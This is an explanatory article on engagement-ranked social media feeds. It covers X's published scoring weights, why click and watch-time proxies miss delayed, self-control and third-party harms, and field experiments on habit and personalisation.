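# Engagement-trained recommender systems and the harms that appear later

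## What does a recommender learn from, and how soon?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos or posts, for each user of an online service. These systems produce the feeds on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, as well as streaming home pages and many shopping pages. Large social platforms order items mostly by predicting whether each user will click, watch, like, reply to or share them. This behaviour, when recorded, is called engagement. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and industry veterans, uses the term broadly to include comments, reposts and dwell time, which is how long a post stays on the user's screen.

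Engagement data arrives quickly and in large amounts, and engagement is closely tied to advertising revenue. It also serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters, which here is whether the feed did the user any good. But a user can engage with a feed that doesn't benefit them. They may click a headline and feel cheated a moment later, or enjoy scrolling every evening and notice after a year that they sleep worse. Delayed harms, such as the lost sleep, appear only after training has rewarded the system for causing them, and they can affect the user or other people.

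Researchers still dispute how large these harms are and whether some of them exist at all, but legislators have acted anyway. Moehring and colleagues count more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 US states in 2023 and 2024, more than a dozen of which became law.

### From a pool of posts to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, offers the best view of how a recommender works because it has published much of its code, with releases in 2023, 2025, and January, May and August 2026. The 15 May version laid out the structure without the numbers, which the 13 August release added. Building a feed takes six steps: gathering candidates, predicting actions, combining the predictions, ordering, logging the response, and retraining.

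When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers candidates mainly from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and a search for posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before, according to the description accompanying the May code (X, 2026). Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the pool at about 1,700 posts in the 2025 code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the August 2026 code, written with AI help, puts it at a few thousand. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

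A neural network then uses the user's engagement history and each remaining post to estimate the probability of each action on a list. The May version listed fifteen actions, including liking the post, replying to it, reporting it and muting its author. By the blogger's count, the August code makes about sixty predictions, some of them durations. X's engineers say they have removed every hand-made feature from the model and most of the rules of thumb around it. The system therefore determines what is relevant to a user almost entirely from past engagement.

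The predictions then have to become one number. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Such a weighted sum is a scoring formula. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish predicting how a user will react from deciding how much each reaction is worth. Data can show that a prediction is wrong, but the weights are the platform's judgment, and no number of clicks can show that a weight is wrong.

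X sorts posts by score, then adjusts the order. It lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author and of posts from accounts the user does not follow. It keeps 50 posts, runs final checks on whether it may show them, and displays 35.

The service logs how the user responds to each post, including when they scroll past it. Engineers train the model on these logs to bring its forecasts closer to what people did. YouTube's own explanation, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, describes the platform's system as learning every day from more than 80 billion signals.

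The engagement log is biased because the feed's own ordering influences what people choose. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of a Reddit feed with the same ten posts rotated into different positions, and asked them to pick one to three that they would like to read. Moving a post from the top to places six to ten cut its odds of selection by about 40%. Participants rarely named position as a reason, and they rated the post as no less relevant or trustworthy in the lower place. The choices had no consequences, so the exact figure may not carry over to a live feed. Still, a model trained on such choices without correcting for position will overestimate the appeal of posts shown near the top.

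### One formula, two orders

This invented example has one viewer, a set of weights and three posts: a friend's holiday photo, a stranger's angry post about a local election, and an explainer on heat pumps.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(repost) | Score if a reply weighs 10 | Score if a reply weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Angry post | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
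| Explainer | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Both columns of scores use a weight of 1 for a like and 5 for a repost. When a reply has a weight of 10, the angry post ranks first, because its reply forecast of 0.06 contributes 0.60 of its total score of 0.75. When the reply weight is 2, the photo ranks first, the explainer second and the angry post last. The viewer and the forecasts are the same in both cases, and the order changes only because somebody at the invented platform chose a different reply weight.

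X's real weights are closer to those in the first column. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report on the August release, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 5 for a reply. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), an agency's reading of the same code, gives the same figures. According to Li and Gao, a reply had a weight of 13.5 in 2023, while likes and reposts had the same weights as now. With the invented probabilities, the angry post outscores the photo under both sets of weights, but its lead shrinks from 0.86 against 0.43 in 2023 to 0.35 against 0.26 in 2026.

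Later adjustments can then reverse the ranking that the sum produces. X multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, which lowers the angry post to 0.26. The August code adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by people who follow each other, which raises the friend's photo to 0.56. Much of the feed's character, as users experience it, comes from settings like these.

The August list includes larger weights, such as 20 for copying a link to a post and −234 for reporting one. Each weight multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will take the action, not the number of people who already have. Because a like weighs 0.5, people quickly began to repeat that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note on 14 August to correct the mistake. As Antipov relays the note, the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so on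 average the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

Because the predictions are added up, a strong forecast of one reaction can make up for a weak forecast of any other, which Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. They rebuilt the 2023 algorithm, calibrated a simulation on posts about the 2024 US election, and tried different formulas. Changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of posts that link to low-credibility sites, and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations did reduce that exposure. This result depends on treating a reply as a sign of thought. In their data, replies do make up a smaller share of the engagement on low-credibility posts (33%, against 46% on high-credibility ones), but quarrels also produce replies, as the angry post in the table does. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For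 You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that found a related problem in X's feed, which counts outrage as interest.

How closely the public code matches the running service is uncertain. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in the 2025 version where the live system depends on something missing from the release, and they note that X can override a published default such as the 0.75. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers trained and ran the August scoring model, which is better evidence than earlier releases offered. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X still withholds the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Weights also go out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed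 us its algorithm*, discussing the 2023 release, notes that platforms adjust them often, as Facebook did in 2018.

In every published version, the terms of the sum are things the viewer does on the app, to the post or its author, usually within moments of seeing it. Of these, following the author, which has a weight of 4, is the closest to a lasting judgment. Each predicted second of dwell time adds 0.004, so two minutes and five seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

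### The clocks

The system logs a click or a like within seconds, and watch time within minutes, once the viewer finishes or stops watching. Retention, which is whether a user returns after a set interval such as a day, can't be measured until that interval has passed.

Engineers compare two versions of a feed by running an A/B test. Software randomly assigns live users to the current version or a changed one, and after some days or weeks the engineers compare the averages. A holdout is a longer test in which the platform keeps a group of users on the older version for months while everyone else receives the changes. Moehring and colleagues want the law to require holdouts of at least 12 months, running continuously, with published results and an outside audit.

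| Outcome | When the platform can know it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Click, like, reply | Seconds | The next trained model |
| Watch time, dwell time | Seconds to minutes | The next trained model |
| Return visit | A day to several weeks | Mainly the staff's choice between versions |
| Gap between the groups in an A/B test | Days to weeks | The staff's choice of weights and models |
| Gap between users and a holdout | Months to a year or more | The same choice, if the platform keeps a holdout |
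| Change of habit, belief or mood | Months to years | Nothing, unless somebody sets out to measure it |

Slow effects are lost at different steps. Changes in mood are lost at logging, because a user who feels lower in March than in October doesn't press a button to record it. Regret about a wasted evening is also lost at logging, because it comes the next morning and concerns the whole evening, while the log records reactions to individual posts.

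Habit does show up in the log, but training treats the resulting activity as success. A person who has begun to open the app without meaning to will open it more often, and each visit adds clicks and time spent. An A/B test that counts visits will also score the increase as a gain.

The data used to retrain a recommender don't show whether the feed changed a person's beliefs or tastes. Suppose a feed shows someone many posts about one grievance, and the person comes to care about it. The clicks are real, and the next model learns to predict them well. But the data don't record what the person would have cared about under a different feed, so an interest the feed produced looks the same as one the person already had.

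The formula leaves out harm to third parties even earlier, when it combines the predictions, because it adds up only the viewer's own likely actions. If the replies under the angry post drive its author off the platform, no term in the viewer's score reflects that.

Better record-keeping would not fully solve this. If a platform asked every user about their mood twice a year, somebody who loads a feed of 35 posts five times a day would see about 31,500 posts between surveys, and one answer couldn't be traced to the posts that affected it. A randomized test can show that one version of the feed left people worse off than another, but training needs an evaluation of each post. So evidence that takes months to appear, where it exists, mostly affects the feed when staff read test results and decide to change something, and Moehring and colleagues point out that companies reward product teams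 for short-term gains in usage.

Slow effects are also hard to detect in short tests because they are still small when the test ends. An effect that grows steadily over a year has reached one twenty-sixth of its size after two weeks. The number of users a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so detecting the effect at two weeks takes about 676 times as many users as detecting it at the end of the year. Platforms with a billion users can sometimes run tests that large for clicks, but not for moods and opinions, which they would have to ask users about.

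Some measurements do cover longer periods. The YouTube post reports that after the company demoted salacious, tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on them. X's August code has a switch for withholding some posts for experiments, which the blogger found set to zero. The switch withholds particular posts from particular viewers, so researchers could use it to measure the effect of missing certain posts, but not, by itself, the effect of a year under a different feed.

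### YouTube moves the clock a few minutes

In 2012 YouTube became an early example of a platform replacing a quick signal, views, with a slightly slower one, watch time. It had built its search and suggestion features to increase views, and its announcement to video-makers, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, conceded that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that people went on to watch. The later YouTube post gives an example. Somebody looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. They try the next suggestion and find another fan, and so on until they reach the real footage. Each click on a fan video counted as a success, even though the viewer was looking for something else.

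The YouTube engineer Cristos Goodrow told WNYC Studios' *YouTube's Reply Girls and Other Irrelevant Videos* that the old method was like a camera shop recommending whatever most customers buy. Watch time, he said, was more like hearing from customers after the purchase how much they liked the camera. The new system favoured videos that lengthened the whole visit, counting the next view and the ones after it.

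By YouTube's own account, views fell 20% at once. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) dates the drop of about 20% to a single day in mid-March. YouTube's announcement reports that total viewing time rose immediately and kept rising. These are the company's figures, but they are consistent with each other, because if people find the video they want on the first try instead of the fourth, views fall without anyone losing anything.

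YouTube could make this repair because the old proxy's failures showed up quickly in its logs. The viewer who abandoned the bedroom commentary did so within a minute or two, so engineers only had to measure the reward a few minutes later. A harm that takes six months to appear is not recorded in the logs of the visit that contributed to it.

When YouTube announced the new measure, it assumed that people who watched more were happier with what they had found, and that its partners would earn more as well. In the later post, the engineer concedes that not all watch time is equal, and recalls staying up late watching random videos when the time could have gone to learning a language. That night would still have counted as a good one by minutes watched. YouTube has since added satisfaction surveys to its signals.

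## How can a feed hold people longer and serve them worse?

A person who spends more time on a feed may be enjoying it more, or may be having trouble putting it down. They may also enjoy it now and be worse off next year, or enjoy it in a way that harms someone else. Critics of engagement ranking often treat these three problems as one. The problems need separate names because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

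An endorsement gap is the difference between what a user does and what they would approve of if asked at that moment. For example, a man who meant to spend five minutes on his phone is still scrolling after forty, and if a friend asked whether he wanted to be, he would say no. He already knows this, and it is missing from the platform's log only because nobody asked him.

A delay gap is the difference between what a user enjoys now and a harm that nobody can see yet. Suppose a teenager likes following fitness accounts and would say so in any survey, but a year later she thinks worse of her body because of them. Asking her today would not reveal the harm, because she doesn't know about it yet.

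A third-party gap is the difference between the user's gain and the harm to other people. Readers may enjoy a post that mocks a local teacher and never regret it, but the teacher is harmed, often the same evening.

Only the delay gap is a problem of timing. A platform could narrow the endorsement gap by asking users better questions today, and the third-party gap by giving weight to people other than the viewer, but neither step would reveal harm that hasn't appeared yet. One evening can involve more than one gap, as when somebody scrolls past midnight, regrets it at once, and loses sleep that affects them over the following months. But a survey in which people say they dislike what they have just seen is evidence only of an endorsement gap, and doesn't show whether harm follows later.

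### A user with two minds

Platforms that rank by engagement rely on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a user for whom this assumption fails. It opens with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right.

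The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The user sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and the impulsive self reacts to each one first. If the item appeals to it, which happens with probability *p*, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The researchers call *p* the content's moreishness. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

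While the reflective self is interested, it gets an average value of *v* from each item. After each item, it stays interested with probability *q* and otherwise has had enough. Each item also takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, knowing how long, on average, the impulsive self will keep it there.

A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item is worth *v* − *W*. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the user leaves only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives:

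items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value of the visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, so engagement and welfare are both zero. The unwanted items in the second phase increase engagement but reduce welfare.

The following numbers are invented, with *W* set to 1.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | *v* | Items per visit | Value of the visit |
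|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 10 | 10 |
| Better content | 0 | 0.95 | 2.05 | 20 | 21 |
| More moreish content | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 14 | 6 |
| Much more moreish content | 0.909 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 20 | 0 |
| Content both more moreish and more enjoyable | 0.68 | 0.90 | 2.68 | 12 | 14.7 |
| The same change taken further | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.95 | 29 | 0.5 |

Better content doubles the length of the visit and slightly more than doubles its value. Much more moreish content also doubles the length but wipes out the value, because ten unwanted items cancel the benefit of the ten wanted ones. A platform that recorded only the length of visits would see 20 items in both cases. If the platform raised *p* a little further, to 0.92, the unwanted phase would grow to 11.5 items and the user would stop opening the app. Engagement would climb steadily and then fall to nothing,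 which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to quitting an addictive product "cold turkey".

The last two rows describe content that becomes more enjoyable as it becomes more moreish, with *v* rising by 0.1 for every 0.1 added to *p*. The user benefits from this up to a moreishness of about 0.68. Beyond that, the value to the user falls because the unwanted items take away more than the extra enjoyment adds, while visits keep getting longer. Making content more moreish is therefore not always bad for the user, and the point at which it becomes bad can't be identified from the length of visits.

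A feed can also hold people longer and serve them worse even when they have perfect self-control. The researchers prove that when the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best one, it is either more moreish or it keeps the user interested for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos that could have been short. Suppose a viewer with perfect self-control watches a two-video repair guide with a *v* of 6 and a *q* of 0.5, and the visit is worth 10. A drawn-out version with a *v* of 1.5 and a *q* of 0.9 lasts ten videos and is worth 5. YouTube's switch from views to watch time stopped rewarding videos that people abandoned, but if all these videos are the same length, the drawn-out guide gets five times as much watch time.

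A platform that maximizes engagement comes close to maximizing welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. The researchers prove a limit on the user's loss in this case. For example, if *p* never exceeds 0.1, *v* stays within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed holds people for ten items, the user loses at most about 1.2 from a visit worth roughly 10. But the platform doesn't observe *p*, *q* or *v*, so it can't tell from the length of visits whether it meets these conditions.

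### A platform that means well

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform can serve its users badly even without the need to sell advertising, which many people blame for bad feeds. The platform aims only to make its users happy, but it observes how long they stay and not what they get out of it. A browser plug-in designed to re-rank a feed for the user's benefit would also favour whatever kept the user there if it learned only from the user's activity.

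The researchers accept that profit may be a large part of the problem, but they argue that better motives would not be enough to fix it. If they are right, a subscription service with no adverts could still have an endorsement gap.

This argument assumes that the platform can observe only behaviour, but the researchers suggest several ways it could learn more. It could check whether changes that lengthen visits also raise satisfaction in surveys. It could count how many people open the app as well as how long they stay, since longer visits from fewer people suggest content that is moreish but not much valued. It could also insert a reminder to take a break. Someone whose reflective self is still interested will carry on, while someone staying on impulse will often leave, so a rush of departures after the reminder is a sign of high moreishness. The model explains how a well-meaning platform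 could make the mistake, but a platform that went years without running such checks has a weaker excuse.

### Temptation and the other things a user could be doing

The two-self model concerns how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, modelled which item they pick. In their account every item has some enrichment, which is the value the user gets from it, and some temptation, which is its pull at the moment of choosing. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

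choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much enrichment counts in the user's choices. The user chooses among the recommended items and one outside option, meaning whatever else they could do at that moment. The invented scores below use a λ of 0.25, for a user strongly swayed by temptation.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
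|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Popular science video | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.50 |
| Outside option: a gambling site | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Outside option: revising for an exam | 10 | 3 | 4.75 |

Suppose the user's alternative one evening is the gambling site. If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user goes off to gamble and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends only the popular science video, the user watches it and gets 6. Adding the cat video lowers this to 2, because the user picks it instead. An extra recommendation can therefore hurt the user in this model, contrary to the standard view that it can't because the user is free to ignore it. Anwar and colleagues point out that, in theory, there is no limit to the damage a tempting enough item can do.

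The best recommendation also depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. For a student who should be revising, the popular science video has an enrichment of 6, while revising has an enrichment of 10. The platform does better to recommend the documentary, because the student will turn it down and revise instead. The gambler and the student both click on the popular science video, and their clicks look the same in the log.

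Recommending only worthy items doesn't solve the problem, because users may turn them down. One of the researchers chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, as their first DVD from Netflix. They sent it back unwatched four months later and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. The researchers prove that a platform with full knowledge of its users should recommend, at each step, the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user turns it down and does something else.

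They tested the method in simulations with 1,000 artificial users and 250 items, and on real film ratings from the MovieLens website, for which they had to reconstruct the clicks. It beat ranking by clicks and ranking by ratings in every scenario they reported. However, the artificial users chose according to the model's own formula, so the simulations show only that the method would work if people behave this way. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings when the alternatives to the platform were worse than its content, because it kept users away from those alternatives. The researchers think their results apply more to YouTube and Netflix, where people select what to watch, than to X or Instagram, where seeing a post is more or less the same as consuming it.

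A system that withholds tempting videos can be criticized as paternalistic. Anwar and colleagues reply that they add no moral standard of their own, and that every recommender has to serve either the self that chooses in the moment or the self that has longer-term goals. They suggest letting users choose between their system and an engagement-based one, and argue that a user with two selves would always choose theirs. That conclusion follows from how they define the selves, and they didn't offer real people the choice.

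### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked Twitter users what they thought of their feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. This chronological feed is a useful comparison because it reflects the user's own choices about whom to follow.

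Participants then saw both sets of tweets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported whether the tweet was hostile to the other side and how they now felt about each side. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance. They measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much answers normally vary, so that they could compare results across questions. An effect of 0.1 SD is conventionally considered small.

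Engagement ranking selected tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 SD), more partisan (0.24 SD) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD) than those in the chronological feed. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The ranked tweets left readers feeling 0.17 SD worse about the other side and 0.08 SD better about their own. The researchers had expected the ranking to leave people happier and calmer, because platforms test whether their feeds bring users back. Readers did report slightly more happiness (0.12 SD), but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

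When asked what they wanted to see, participants rated the engagement feed's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 SD, but rated the engagement feed's political tweets lower, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so the extra time came with little extra approval overall and less approval of political tweets. This is direct evidence of an endorsement gap, though the gap is modest and depends on the subject.

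In a further analysis that they had not preregistered, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference, or what users say they value. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier.

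But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The new feed also did not detectably improve how readers felt about the two sides, compared with the engagement feed. The researchers warn that ranking by stated preference could increase people's exposure to content they already agree with. They contrast this with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which found that such ranking reduced favouritism toward people of the user's own race or religion. To explain the difference, they suggest that political loyalty may be partly something people endorse on reflection, not just an impulse.

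For political content, then, closing the endorsement gap can leave the third-party gap open, because people may sincerely want posts that insult their opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without such hostility, the feed contained much less of it and did not show readers more posts from their own side. This suggests that a platform could reduce both gaps, but only by adding a judgment that users' ratings don't provide.

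The audit's participants were younger than Twitter's users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The stated-preference ranking had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so it could not promote civil posts from opponents that neither feed contained. The researchers took a single snapshot and recorded reactions straight after each tweet, so the audit can't show whether the feelings lasted. It measures the endorsement gap and part of the third-party gap, but not the delay gap.

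### Is choice good evidence of value?

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that choices are still the best evidence available. Users give up time for what they choose, whereas in a survey they can claim better taste than they have without giving up anything. They also know their own circumstances better than a platform or a researcher does, and they can leave if the feed is bad. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) treats choices as imperfect proxies for welfare, but it cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues that supports the defenders. Personalized rankings left consumers in that experiment substantially better off than a list of bestsellers did, though the gains were uneven. The small overall preference for Twitter's engagement feed also supports the defenders' view.

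The freedom to leave gives users some protection. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models a platform whose users become less likely to return as bad experiences add up. If the platform cares about future revenue, it can earn more over time by giving up some income now to keep users satisfied. How much it gives up depends on how strongly satisfaction affects whether people come back, so the platform has little reason to improve for someone who returns out of habit even after a bad visit.

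In the two-self model the protection is weaker still. When a platform can make its content steadily more moreish, engagement peaks at the point where the visit is worth nothing to the user, because making the content any more moreish would drive them away. The fact that people stay shows only that they expect the visit to be no worse than the alternative, not that the feed serves them well.

The objection to surveys is harder to answer, because participants in the Twitter audit may have denied liking political quarrels that they enjoy, and the researchers had no independent measure of what was good for people. But users' choices also conflict. The same person may scroll for an hour and then set a limit on the app, and anyone who treats choices as evidence of what people value has to say which of the two counts. In the two-self model, the decision to open the app is better evidence because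 the reflective self makes it, although a video embedded in a friend's message can bypass that decision. The next section covers field experiments on self-control, which involve these more deliberate choices.

The defence doesn't apply to third-party harms, because the person choosing isn't the one harmed. It also fails for delayed harms, even when the user is entirely rational. The two-self model includes no such harms. Kleinberg and colleagues note that moreishness, unlike formal models of addiction, leaves out how past use changes what a person gets from later use. In their model, the reflective self also correctly judges the average value of a visit.

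Suppose each item in the earlier table also does 1.2 units of harm to the user's sleep or mood a year later. The starting feed's value falls from 10 to −2, because its ten items do 12 units of later harm. The value of the feed with better content falls from 21 to −3, because its twenty items do 24 units. The improvement that looked best for the user has left them worse off. Because the user doesn't know about the later harm, they would still open the app gladly, rate it highly in a survey and see no reason to set a limit.

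## Do feeds build habits that users regret?

Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. A self-control problem means using something more than one planned to, or more than one would have chosen in advance. Either can occur without the other. Someone who practises the guitar every evening may want to play more each week and be glad of it, while a guest who eats more chips than they meant to at a party may not crave them the next day. Economists usually reserve the word "addiction" for the combination of the two, in which giving in today makes tomorrow's temptation stronger.

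Habits and self-control problems both appear in a platform's log as more time spent. To detect a habit, researchers can pay people to use an app less for a few weeks and then stop paying. If use stays below its old level for a while, a habit has probably weakened. To detect a self-control problem, they can offer people a way to limit their own later use, with no reward for accepting. People who expect to stick to their plans have little reason to want such a limit.

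### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, used both methods on the same people. In spring 2020 they recruited American adults aged 18 to 64 through Facebook and Instagram adverts that did not mention phone use. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded which app was on screen every five seconds. The researchers tracked use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, the 1,933 people in the analysis averaged 153 minutes a day on these apps.

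A randomly chosen quarter of participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150, which comes to $2.50 per hour given up. While the offer lasted, they used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the comparison group, or 39% less. Their use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. The researchers can't say why the effect lasted. The paid group may have lost an automatic urge to use the apps, drifted out of touch with friends online, or found other things to do.

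Separately, 60% of participants, also chosen at random, could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, some participants could get more after a delay of up to 20 minutes, and others could not. Nobody paid participants to use the limits, but 89% set at least one that was tight enough to matter, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, which is hard to explain unless they expected to use the apps more than they planned.

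Participants understood their habits but mostly did not act on that understanding. They correctly predicted that the group paid to cut back would keep using less after the payments ended. That group heard about the money three weeks in advance, and anyone acting on this understanding would have started cutting back early to make the paid weeks easier. They cut back early by only 12% as much as the researchers' model predicts for such a person.

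This model combines the two results to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use. A charge of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day. If people respond in proportion, a charge of about $1.09 an hour would cut use by 24 minutes a day, as the limits did in their first three weeks. The model therefore puts temptation at $1.09 an hour, meaning that an hour on the apps seems worth that much more in the moment than it did in advance.

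Habit then enlarges the effect. One extra minute a day over three weeks adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three weeks after that and smaller amounts later, or about 0.49 in all. Those added minutes have after-effects too, so the long-run effect of removing temptation is:

24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is 31% of 153. The study measured the 16% but extrapolated the 31%, and one of its results fits poorly with that extrapolation. If habit worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown as old habits faded, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. On the other hand, most of their alternative versions of the model gave figures higher than 31%.

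People also vary widely around the average. At the start, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and most said their phones made their lives better, though 19% said worse. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

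People can overuse an app and still gain from it. The brief estimates the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. It compares this with estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to its American users. But the loss counts only the time that people, by their own judgment at that point, would have spent differently. The researchers couldn't directly estimate how an accumulated habit affects a person's welfare, so their figure leaves out any delayed harm to sleep or mood.

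The experiment also covered whole apps, including messages, searches and friends' posts, so it doesn't show how much of the habit comes from ranking. And it took place before short video filled most of these feeds.

### One more minute

Bao (2026), an economist at Princeton, argues that short videos make self-control harder because they are short. Bao uses data from a US platform for short dramas, where viewers top up their accounts to keep watching. The price does not rise in proportion to the amount bought, which Bao uses to infer how much each viewer planned to watch. For example, if larger top-ups are cheaper per episode, someone who buys several small ones in a row probably hadn't planned to watch that much. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), paying users watch 82.1% more than they intended.

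Bao estimates that temptation affects how people value about the next 11 minutes, on average. Most of a 45-minute episode falls outside that window, so viewers decide whether to start one much as they would have in advance. A one-minute episode falls entirely within the window, and so does the next one, so viewers make dozens of small decisions under temptation instead of one large decision that temptation affects less.

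A viewer who buys a little to try a series, and then likes it, would leave a purchase record similar to that of a viewer who can't stop, so the 82.1% depends on how well Bao's model separates the two. People who pay for serial dramas may also differ from people scrolling a free feed, where no plot carries over from one video to the next.

Evidence about TikTok is mostly correlational. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) links just over 100 people's usage logs to their answers on an addiction questionnaire. In one version of the analysis, the group most likely to be addicted watched about 1.8 times as much as the group least likely to be, with gaps between sessions less than half as long. They did not watch significantly more videos per session. This fits a habit of opening the app better than a habit of staying on it, but heavy users may simply like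 TikTok more.

### Switching off the personal ranking

Several experiments come closer to isolating the recommender's effect by keeping people on the app but taking away their personalised feed. In *For you vs. for everyone* (Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter, 2025), 88 TikTok users spent a week on their ordinary feed and the next week on a less personalised one. In the second week they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and felt more in control, but they also enjoyed it less. Everyone changed feeds at the same point and there was no comparison group, so some of the drop could have come from the passage of time or from being watched.

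A larger trial with a comparison group reached a similar result. EU law requires the biggest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025) used that option in a two-week experiment with 612 people, reported in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*. Turning personalisation off reduced problematic TikTok use but had no measurable effect on mental health.

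These results support the view that ranking, not just the app around it, makes use harder to control. They don't show that people were better off without ranking. Participants in the Dutch study enjoyed the feed less without personalisation, which suggests that personalisation made it both more pleasant and harder to leave.

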